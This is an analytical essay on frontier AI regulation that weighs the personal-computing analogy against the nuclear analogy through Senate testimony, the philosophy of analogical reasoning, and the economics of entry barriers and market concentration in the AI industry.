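# Is frontier AI more like personal computing or nuclear technology? What each comparison implies for regulation

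## The two comparisons and who makes them

Frontier AI is the most capable general AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. A small number of developers lead that work, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments are still deciding how to regulate them, and much of the debate relies on comparisons with older technologies. Some people compare frontier AI with personal computing, which was cheap to enter, spread quickly and needed no licence. They usually conclude that the state should mostly leave developers alone and deal with harmful uses as they arise. Others compare it with nuclear technology, which was costly, dangerous and tightly controlled by states, so they usually want the state to decide who may build frontier AI at all.

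The two views clashed most sharply in a dispute over meetings in Washington in May 2024. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, described the meetings that December on a podcast with the journalist Bari Weiss. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he called them "absolutely horrifying" and said they weighed heavily in his decision to endorse Donald Trump. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quotes his claim that Biden officials expected AI to come down to "two or three big companies working closely with the government". By his account, this made funding AI startups pointless. Andreessen says he objected that nobody can restrict mathematics that is already public. He says the officials answered that the government had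 classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and taken them out of open research, and that it could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI.

Andreessen named no official, which makes his account hard to check. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected it on the same podcast later that month. He said OpenAI had met with the administration and other companies but had heard no plan to let only a few firms build AI and then give them orders. "Never anything like that," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. His denial covers only the meetings OpenAI attended, so both men may be describing real conversations. The policy that the Biden administration made public was much milder than restricting AI to two or three firms. Even Senator Ted Cruz, attacking Biden's executive order on AI at a hearing in May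 2025, described it as groundwork for audits, risk assessments and certifications (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

### The nuclear comparison

Altman had by then endorsed a different kind of nuclear comparison. On 16 May 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee, where Senator Peter Welch said that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence, and that nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent testing. Altman replied, "I think it's a great analogy," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Earlier in the session he had asked for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.

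Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a field. Altman answered that the scheme was for systems that would come after the models of 2023, as developers approached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, also favoured licensing but thought the Food and Drug Administration was the closer model, because a drug company has to show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms.

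Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that AI researchers needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed, and that the world needed to put in as much effort as it had put into avoiding nuclear war.

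The statement and Welch's remark support different conclusions, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. The signatories said how bad the outcome could be but proposed no particular rule. Welch's claim was about procedure, and a licence can make sense for dangers far smaller than extinction.

### The computing comparison

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a typical version of the computing comparison in September 2023. He told Wang (2023), in *What Builders Talk About When They Talk About AI*, that the previous year had shown the potential of the AI platform "in the same light as the personal computer or the smartphone". He meant that a bundle of technologies had arrived on which many people would build new things. Scott was describing what AI is good for, and made no argument there about danger or regulation. He had signed the extinction statement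 four months earlier, which is consistent with the comparison because a technology can be a platform for thousands of new businesses and also carry a small chance of catastrophe.

Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, made a more exact version of the computing comparison in *Software is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk to an audience made up largely of students. He compared today's AI to the computing of the 1960s, when computers cost so much that many users shared time on one central machine through terminals, an arrangement known as time-sharing. In his comparison, the large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) is the central machine, and its users are "thin clients" who reach it over a network. On this view, the personal computing revolution has not happened yet for AI.

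Karpathy compared today's AI to the stage before personal computers, when machines were expensive and had few owners, so his comparison doesn't support the claim that AI already resembles the personal computer industry. According to Circleback's notes, *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, he also likened AI developers to electricity companies, which spend heavily on a grid and then sell metered access, and to chip factories, which have huge capital costs and closely held secrets. A regulator who relies on the personal computing comparison is relying on a forecast that AI will become cheap enough to move from shared machines to people's desks.

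### How developers make, copy and sell a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer shows it text and other data, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. After a huge number of repetitions, the model predicts well enough to summarise a document or write a program. In written testimony excerpted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*, Altman described such models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines", similar to a phone's auto-complete but far larger and more complex.

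This process is called training, and it produces numbers called the model's weights. Engineers measure the calculation it requires, called compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute is much of why training is expensive. In 2023 Amodei told Wang that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two, and that he expected models costing around $1 billion the following year.

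Copying a trained model costs very little. Willison (2023) repeats a calculation from one of Karpathy's lectures about Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Each weight takes up two bytes, so the model is a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

The developer's handling of the file largely determines how much control anyone has afterwards. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Consumers pay a subscription, and other companies pay to connect their software through an application programming interface (API). Altman told the Senate that OpenAI earned its money in these two ways. A developer who sells access can also watch for misuse. Altman gave the example of someone generating false election messages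 in bulk, which OpenAI could detect even if a single message would get through.

Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and no company can monitor or recall those copies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026.

Other companies train no frontier models and build products on models trained by others. As Scott told Wang, "the model is not the product". Karpathy's example was Cursor, a program for writing code, whose users can choose a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, much as the same application can run on Windows, Linux or a Mac.

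Which comparison seems natural depends a good deal on which part of the business a person sees. Training a frontier model resembles heavy industry, while building a product on one resembles the software business of the 1980s. Startup investors mostly see the product side.

### Weapons and power, hardware and software

The word "nuclear" covers two technologies that governments treat very differently. States build and own nuclear weapons, and the main aim of policy is to keep designs and materials away from everyone else. Companies may own nuclear power plants and sell the electricity, and the main aim of policy is to prevent accidents. US law separated the two in the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954. Senator Lindsey Graham made the same distinction at the 2023 hearing, saying that the atom bomb had put a cloud over humanity, while nuclear power might help with climate change, and that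 a commission decided who could build a plant. The officials in Andreessen's story were talking about weapons, since the state classified physics to keep bombs from spreading, while Welch was talking about power. Secrecy and licensing are different policies, so we can infer little about one from evidence that the other worked.

Even people who agree that nuclear power is the right precedent can disagree about its lesson. Andreessen told the Hoover Institution that President Nixon had planned a thousand new nuclear plants by 2000, and that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prevented it. He sees that history as a warning about regulators, while Welch and Graham cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model.

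"Personal computing" is similarly ambiguous, because it covers both hardware and software. Each extra computer costs money to make, while a program costs money to write but almost nothing to copy. Frontier AI also combines the two. The chips and data centres are large, expensive hardware, and Karpathy's time-sharing comparison is about them. The weights, once they exist, behave like software. Technology investors quarrelled over this point in March 2024, and the headline of *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) includes the question "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, so the question likens publishing weights to publishing the bomb. The parallel is imperfect, because a bomb still has to be built from its design, while anyone with the weights can run the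 model as soon as they rent the chips.

Altman's story at the 2025 hearing similarly obscures the difference between making a technology and using it. He set aside his script to recall learning to program on a home computer in an attic in St. Louis, and said he hoped a child in the same room was now up late with ChatGPT, working out what company to start. The story shows how cheaply people can use AI and build on it. But although Altman could write complete software on his home computer, the child could not train a frontier model on one.

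### Where the comparisons disagree, and who gains

The two comparisons reflect disagreements about market structure, safety risk and state control. The disagreement about market structure concerns how many firms can build and sell frontier models. Altman told Senator Cory Booker in 2023 that many people would develop models but that "a relatively small number of providers" would work at the leading edge. He saw some benefit in that, since regulators would have fewer firms to watch, while Marcus saw a danger of oligarchy. The disagreement about safety risk is over how bad the worst plausible failure would be. At the start of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley framed it as a choice between the printing press and the atom bomb, and said he did not know the answer.

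By the summer of 2026, the industry's leading figures held views across the whole range on state control, meaning how much a government should decide before anyone builds or releases a model. Axios reported that Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted powerful AI spread widely, that Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips, and that Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary reviews that could later become binding.

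The answer to one of the three questions does not determine the answers to the others. Someone can expect only a few firms in the market and still oppose licensing, on the ground that a licence would protect those firms from competition. Someone else can expect many developers and want strict controls for that reason.

Nearly everyone quoted here has money at stake. Andreessen's firm manages more than $40 billion, and a rule that reserved AI for two or three companies would ruin much of its business in startups. But he also has ties to a large company. He told the Hoover Institution that he had been on the board of Facebook, now Meta. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile commentary, attributes his support for Trump to a wish for access and power. His firm also published the interviews in which Scott made the personal computer comparison, and Scott's employer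 sells the platform he was praising. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies train and run models. On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and a licence that they could afford and a newcomer could not would protect them from competition. Marcus warned the Senate of this outcome, in which "only the big players can do it". Altman told the senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that startups and open-source projects should have room to work.

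These interests are a reason to check each speaker's claims, but they do not show that any of the claims are false. Altman's case is harder to interpret than most because his position has changed while his company's basic interest has not. Two years after praising the reactor analogy, he told the Senate that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". In July 2026 he said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release, but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). By then the government was developing a voluntary framework under which officials might examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra,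 OpenAI's next model, and said that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it".

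## What an argument from analogy must show

Senator Welch's remark about reactors was an argument from analogy. So is the claim that governments should leave AI alone because they left computers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form: two things are alike in certain known respects, one of them has some further feature, and so the other plausibly has it too. When the further feature is a policy, the argument goes like this:

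1. The known case had property P, and policy Q served it well.
2. AI has property P.
3. So AI should get policy Q.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a simple example: AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, governments regulate cigarettes, and so they should regulate AI. Anyone who argues this way relies on three premises:

- AI really has P, in the same sense as the known case.
- P is the reason Q worked. If Q worked for some other reason, it doesn't matter that AI has P.
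- No difference between AI and the known case would stop Q from working for AI.

Counting similarities is not enough to support an argument from analogy. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is the same length as" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody should infer that line segments of equal length do too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with flocking.

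Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed a better method in 1966, which sorts the features of the two things being compared in a table. Known similarities are the positive analogy, and known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features that the familiar thing has and the other may or may not have. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) repeats her simplest example, in which somebody wonders whether there are humans on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spheres (positive), only the Earth has an atmosphere (negative), and it is unknown whether the moon has humans (neutral). Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the feature in question, and she rejected any analogy in which the two things differed in something essential.

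Which features are essential depends on the conclusion, though. The moon's lack of an atmosphere matters a great deal to whether humans live there, but not to whether it has mountains. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* illustrates this with Galileo, who saw shadows on the moon like those that mountains cast on Earth. He correctly inferred that the moon had mountains, because sunlight casts shadows in the same way in both places. He also found depressions that look like seas, but they hold no water, so comparing the same two bodies supported one good inference and one bad one. Similarly, we can't usefully answer whether AI is like nuclear technology until somebody names the policy that is supposed to follow.

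### "Reactors are licensed, so license AI"

Welch's argument, written out in full, is that reactors are dangerous and licensing has served them well, that AI is dangerous too, and that governments should therefore license AI. Hesse's method gives a table like this:

| Nuclear reactors | Frontier AI | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| An accident can hurt people who have no dealings with the operator | A failure or misuse can do the same | Positive |
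| Few organisations can build one | Few developers work at the leading edge | Positive |
| Nobody can copy a finished plant | Anyone with the weights can copy the model | Negative |
| Inspectors can find every plant | Unsettled | Neutral |
| Engineers can check a design against known ways of failing | Unsettled | Neutral |
| Licensing does more good than harm (Andreessen disagrees) | The question at issue | Neutral |

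People who compare AI to nuclear technology usually focus on the danger. Elon Musk, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), has said that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Even if he is right, his claim supports only the premise that AI shares nuclear technology's danger. It also changes the comparison from nuclear power plants to nuclear weapons.

Danger alone does not explain why licensing worked for nuclear technology, though the argument for licensing AI by analogy depends on that premise. Ladders kill people every year, but nobody needs a licence to make one. Licensing lets officials stop a project before it does any harm. This is worth the trouble when the harm would be too large to put right afterwards, when officials can find everyone building the technology, and when they can tell a safe design from an unsafe one. Reactors meet all three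 conditions reasonably well. AI might meet the first but fail the other two.

The official may not be able to judge whether an AI system is safe. Nuclear safety regulation requires operators to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that scholars who want to apply this approach to AI also point to obstacles: the models are opaque, the safety goals may be ambiguous, and much of the relevant information is sensitive. Someone could therefore agree that AI is as dangerous as a reactor and still doubt that a licence would help, because the official would not know what to check.

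The ease of copying weights could also defeat the inference, but only for some kinds of licence. A licence to operate a model would be hard to enforce once thousands of people had copies, whereas a licence to train one would apply before any copies existed.

Welch's argument still gives a reason to investigate licensing. The encyclopedia distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion probable from those that only make it worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he thought it might attract lightning too, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The reactor comparison puts licensing in roughly the same position, as a serious proposal that still needs supporting evidence from AI itself.

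### "Computers needed no licence, so AI needs none"

This argument is weaker as people usually state it, because they don't name a shared property. Two properties could support it. First, personal computing was cheap to enter, so requiring a licence would have kept out many hobbyists and small firms. Second, the harm was usually limited. When a spreadsheet program failed, for example, its user lost some work. The first property is a reason against licensing, and the second explains why it was safe to do without it. The argument needs both, because cheap entry alone would equally justify letting anyone make explosives.

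Frontier AI fits the first property badly. Training a leading model is already very expensive, and no regulator imposed that cost, so leaving training unlicensed would not by itself make it affordable for a garage start-up. The argument is stronger for companies that build products on other people's models, because entering that market is still cheap. Whether the harm is limited is a separate question that cannot be answered from the history of computing.

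In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers" above set thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, cites those thresholds as a mistake because they were set as if a fast-moving technology were static. Still, the government treated the most powerful computers differently from personal computers. Frontier AI is also the most powerful technology of its kind, so the restricted computers may be a closer match for it than personal computers are.

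A better argument against licensing is that anyone who wants to forbid an activity should have to justify it. Many people would accept that principle, but it does not depend on the comparison with computing, and the argument would fail if the case for a licence turned out to be good.

### What scholars get from the nuclear case

Both arguments depend on a claim about why a past policy worked, and such claims are hard to check. As Hatz notes, scholars who use the nuclear precedent concede that there was only one nuclear age, which nobody can rerun under different rules. They may also have the history wrong. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. She is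 replying to the common claim that this line was clear for nuclear technology and that AI has none. Governments negotiated the line over many years and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, has made the most systematic attempt to find out what the comparison is good for. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work on AI and nuclear governance, and followed up the reference lists of what she found. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, those that made no recommendations, and those that only wanted to extend existing law to military AI. That left 43 works, which she sorted into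 four problem areas:

- how societies first tried to control a new and transformative technology
- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Writers on domestic safety were fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear regulators, usually along with aviation or medicines regulators. Those writing about international institutions often discussed an "IAEA for AI", but most stressed the idea's limits, because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and governments disagree about the risks.

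Hatz's main conclusion is that the nuclear case is useful even where the technologies differ, and she gives three reasons. First, researchers can borrow its concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure it would need. Second, it provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. On one account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. Third, it makes bold proposals respectable. Because serious people once proposed an international monopoly on nuclear technology, researchers can propose something similar for AI without seeming absurd.

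This is persuasive for concepts and bold options, which need only be interesting enough to examine, but less so for warnings. "The Baruch Plan failed because it favoured one side, so an AI plan that favours one side will fail" is itself an argument from analogy, and it holds only if the cause of the failure is also present in the new case. Hatz's selection rules also favoured authors who had already found the nuclear case worth studying closely, so the review can show what they use it for but not how often it misleads people.

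### Whether a poor fit misleads policymakers

Critics of the nuclear comparison worry mostly about officials. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI has no input as easy to restrict as uranium or plutonium.

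Maas's survey is the best place to look for evidence that comparisons change policy. He collected 55 comparisons for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "the new electricity", and listed what each draws attention to. Treating AI as ordinary information technology suggests business as usual under that industry's existing rules, while treating it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons suggests proliferation and races between states. He argues that comparisons shape what inventors build, what academics study, what regulators notice, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts apply the law, throughout a technology's life. For example, the American military called the internet "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which helped to expand its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

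The one experiment Maas describes in any detail found a smaller effect. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses, and people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to responses modelled on public health, but a majority of both groups favoured law and order. Because the study was about crime, it doesn't measure how much "AI is like nuclear weapons" would move a legislator. The comparison probably has some influence, but most officials with firm views are likely to keep them.

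Maas would have people who use an analogy ask which features it highlights, which it hides, and what other comparison they could have chosen. He doesn't conclude that they should give up analogies or look for a single correct analogy. In a post that *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* recommends, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further and says people should largely stop relying on analogies when they argue about AI risk. His main complaint is that people choose them selectively. One researcher compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may seem charming when young and attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. Either animal can illustrate a possibility, but neither is evidence about how AI will behave. Barnett allows that past cases can be evidence if somebody gathers all the relevant ones, including counterexamples, and works out how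 often the outcome occurred.

Barnett's objection is strong against both slogans in this debate, because anyone who picks reactors could have picked aircraft or medicines, and anyone who picks personal computers could have picked supercomputers. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes using an analogy to suggest that something might be true from using it to support a belief that it is. The objection is weaker against Hatz, who mostly defends the first use, while Barnett mostly attacks the second. Barnett would replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself, which is right where the evidence exists. But for systems that nobody has built yet, those arguments also depend on judgements about which past trends will continue.

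One response to the selective choice of analogies is to use several at once. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with computing for its pattern of development. In earlier waves of computing, use spread widely while production stayed with a few firms. AI seems to be repeating this pattern, which both slogans miss. But policies based on different comparisons can conflict. Makrehchi draws on the nuclear comparison to recommend export controls on sensitive capabilities, and on the computing one to recommend investment in open models. A government deciding whether to allow publication of a powerful model's weights has to choose between them, and the paper gives no rule for doing so.

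### The properties to test

To choose, a government needs to know which properties each policy depends on and whether AI has them. Five of them matter most.

Cost of entry is what a newcomer must spend to build or sell AI. The case against licensing is strongest where that cost is low, because the licence itself might then be what keeps newcomers out. Speed of spread is how soon others can make or obtain what the leaders have, and it limits how long restricting the leaders can be useful. Severity of harm matters because courts and compensation can deal with many small failures but come too late for a catastrophe.

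Controllable inputs are those a state can count or withhold, such as uranium. Without them, a regulator has to rely on developers to identify themselves. Finally, the technologies differ in their range of uses. A power reactor mostly makes electricity, while the same AI model can draft a contract, write software or help with a diagnosis. This makes it harder to write a single safety test, which is the main reason some people would regulate the uses instead of the model.

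## Barriers to entry: who can build and sell AI

The case against licensing AI depends partly on how easily new firms could enter the market if no licence were required. A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction that keeps new firms out of a market, such as the price of a factory or a licensing requirement.

Some barriers come from economies of scale, which means that each unit costs less to make as a firm makes more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and then one cent on each answer. If it sells 10 billion answers, each costs 11 cents, with ten cents going to training and one to running the model. At a trillion answers, the cost falls to 1.1 cents. A newcomer with few customers has to charge far more or lose money until it catches up. The extreme case is a natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply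 than two or more could, as with the water pipes under a street.

The advantage shrinks at very large volumes. By the same calculation, a firm that sells two trillion answers pays 1.05 cents for each, which hardly threatens a rival paying 1.1 cents. A very large market can therefore support several firms even if training is expensive.

### How personal computing opened up and then closed

Intel developed its first microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, in 1971. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, writes in the magazine Colossus that the chip's inventors only wanted to stop designing new chips for every desktop calculator. Intel later listed its 8080 chip at $360, but a small company called MITS got it for $75 in bulk and put it in the Altair, a kit that hobbyists could buy for about $400 from January 1975 and assemble themselves. MITS barely made a profit. Then MOS Technology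 began selling a rival chip for $25, so Steve Wozniak could afford to build the prototype of the first Apple computer. About twenty companies soon appeared, each with a slightly different machine.

Apple started in 1976 and sold the Apple II from 1977 for about $1,300. IBM, HP and DEC, the established computer makers, stayed out at first because their customers weren't asking for small computers. IBM entered in August 1981 with a machine that started at $1,565, and most of the early firms did not survive. Neumann thinks that Apple lasted only because it had raised $100 million on the stock market in 1980, and that it would have failed if IBM had arrived in 1979.

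IBM was in a hurry, so it bought two crucial parts from other companies, the processor from Intel and the operating system (the program that runs all the others) from Microsoft. Microsoft kept the right to sell its system to anyone else. From 1983 Compaq and then many other firms sold "clones", machines that ran the same software as IBM's, and their competition drove prices down. But nearly every clone maker bought Microsoft's operating system because software companies wrote for it, and most bought Intel's processors for the same reason. By the late 1990s, when the US government took Microsoft to court, Microsoft's system ran on more than nine in ten of these machines.

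In personal computing, entry stayed easy for firms that assembled computers or wrote programs for them, but became very hard for firms that wanted to sell the processor or the operating system. Hobbyists had less than seven years, between the Altair and IBM's entry, in which to found a leading computer maker. If AI follows the same pattern, there will be many sellers at some layers of the industry and one or two at others.

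### What a nuclear plant costs

Nuclear power never had a hobbyist stage. Two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. They cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Westinghouse, which designed them, filed for bankruptcy during construction. In 2017, two South Carolina utilities abandoned two reactors of the same design after spending about $9 billion. Only a handful of companies sell large reactors, and governments own most of these companies, including Russia's Rosatom and France's EDF.

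Frontier AI and nuclear power both require large investments, but an AI developer can spread that investment over more customers. A utility that wants ten plants has to build all ten, and the tenth still costs billions. A developer trains a model once and can then serve it to as many people as it has chips for. AI models therefore have stronger economies of scale than reactors, so if the two cost the same to enter, the market for models would be more likely to end up with only a few sellers.

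### Chips, cloud, models and products

Someone who asks ChatGPT a question relies on at least four kinds of business: designing chips, running the data centres that hold them, training the model, and building the product that the person sees. Some companies do several of these, and Google does all four.

| Layer | What a newcomer has to pay for | Main sellers | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
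| Chips | Years of research, and space in one of very few factories | Nvidia; Google and Amazon design their own | Intel in the 1990s |
| Cloud (computing for rent) | Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Nuclear power |
| Models | Training, staff, data, and enough chips to serve customers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others | Neither is close |
| Products | Programmers, and fees to a model developer | Thousands of firms | Software for personal computers |

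Chips were the most concentrated layer of the AI industry when Korinek and Vipra surveyed it in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They cite a bank's estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. That figure leaves out chips that cloud companies design themselves, which have become a real alternative. Anthropic rents Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, according to the investor site inter.capital.

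On cost, the nuclear comparison fits the cloud layer best. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That would pay for the two Vogtle reactors six times over. The companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole year, including $220 billion by Amazon. Some of this has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Money also doesn't always buy capacity at once. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered late.

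Model developers pay much of their income to suppliers in the layers below. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue as $13 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is also one of OpenAI's main investors. Korinek and Vipra point out that Microsoft was also building competing models and could use its position as a supplier to "strangle" OpenAI. PC clone makers depended on Intel and Microsoft in a similar way, though neither was trying to sell its own personal computers at the time.

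### The price of reaching the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Korinek and Vipra cite this estimate alongside a finding that spending on computing for leading models had grown about 3.1-fold a year over fifteen years. At that rate, the computing for a leading model's training run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and about $1 trillion in 2031.

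Neither figure is a reliable guide. Korinek and Vipra note that no sector can grow faster than the whole economy forever. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and they seldom publish what a training run cost. But such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one.

The total bill is better documented, because Anthropic had to disclose its contracts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from the end of September 2026, and Anthropic must pay for some of the capacity whether or not it uses it. The contracts cover serving customers as well as training models, and serving may be the larger part. *Old Moats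 for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, cites an informal estimate that running ChatGPT may have cost more every week than training its underlying model.

Developers can rent computing instead of owning data centres, and they can pay much of the rent from sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it reached the frontier with about $10 billion of outside money, less than the cost of one Vogtle reactor. But cloud companies sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars only with customers they expect to be able to pay, so a newcomer without revenue would need a very rich backer to follow the same route today.

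### How concentrated the model market is

The number of firms at the frontier has changed quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had a model better than the original GPT-4, and the best four were nearly level on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows users two answers, asks which is better, and gives each model a score. If one model's score is higher by Δ points, the chance that a user prefers its answer is

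1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's model led Anthropic's fourth-place model by 54 points, which gives it about a 58% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison, not much better than even.

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had tied on Epoch AI's capability index. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) calls the frontier "a two-horse race", though Google and the best Chinese developers are close enough that others would count five or six firms.

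Economists usually measure market concentration by sales rather than capability. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percentage points. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the index rises when a big firm takes customers from a small one. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

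The most detailed shares come from surveys by venture capital firms. Menlo Ventures found that OpenAI had half of the business market at the end of 2023 and a quarter by the middle of 2025. Anthropic had taken the lead by then with 32%, as TechBriefly (2025) reported. Menlo's survey at the end of 2025, which Aigazine summarises, gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Cohere, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and others shared the last 4%, according to 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*. The index for those shares is

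40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834,

and the remaining 4% could add no more than 16 points.

A rival survey by Andreessen Horowitz found that OpenAI led instead, with about 56% of what large companies spent on models. The Decoder reports that the executives surveyed expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each.

| Survey | Shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
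| Menlo Ventures, end of 2023 | OpenAI 50, others not listed | At least 2,500 |
| Menlo, mid-2025 (TechBriefly) | Anthropic 32, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9, DeepSeek 1 | 2,131 to 2,300 |
| Menlo, end of 2025 (Aigazine) | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21, Meta 8 | 2,834 to 2,850 |
| a16z, buyers' forecast for 2026 (The Decoder) | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | 3,457 to 3,578 |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey ranks the company it backs as the leader. The samples also differ, since Menlo's mid-2025 survey covered about 150 technical leaders, some at startups, while a16z surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. It is hard to say which survey is more accurate about the leader, but every row of the table is well above 1,800.

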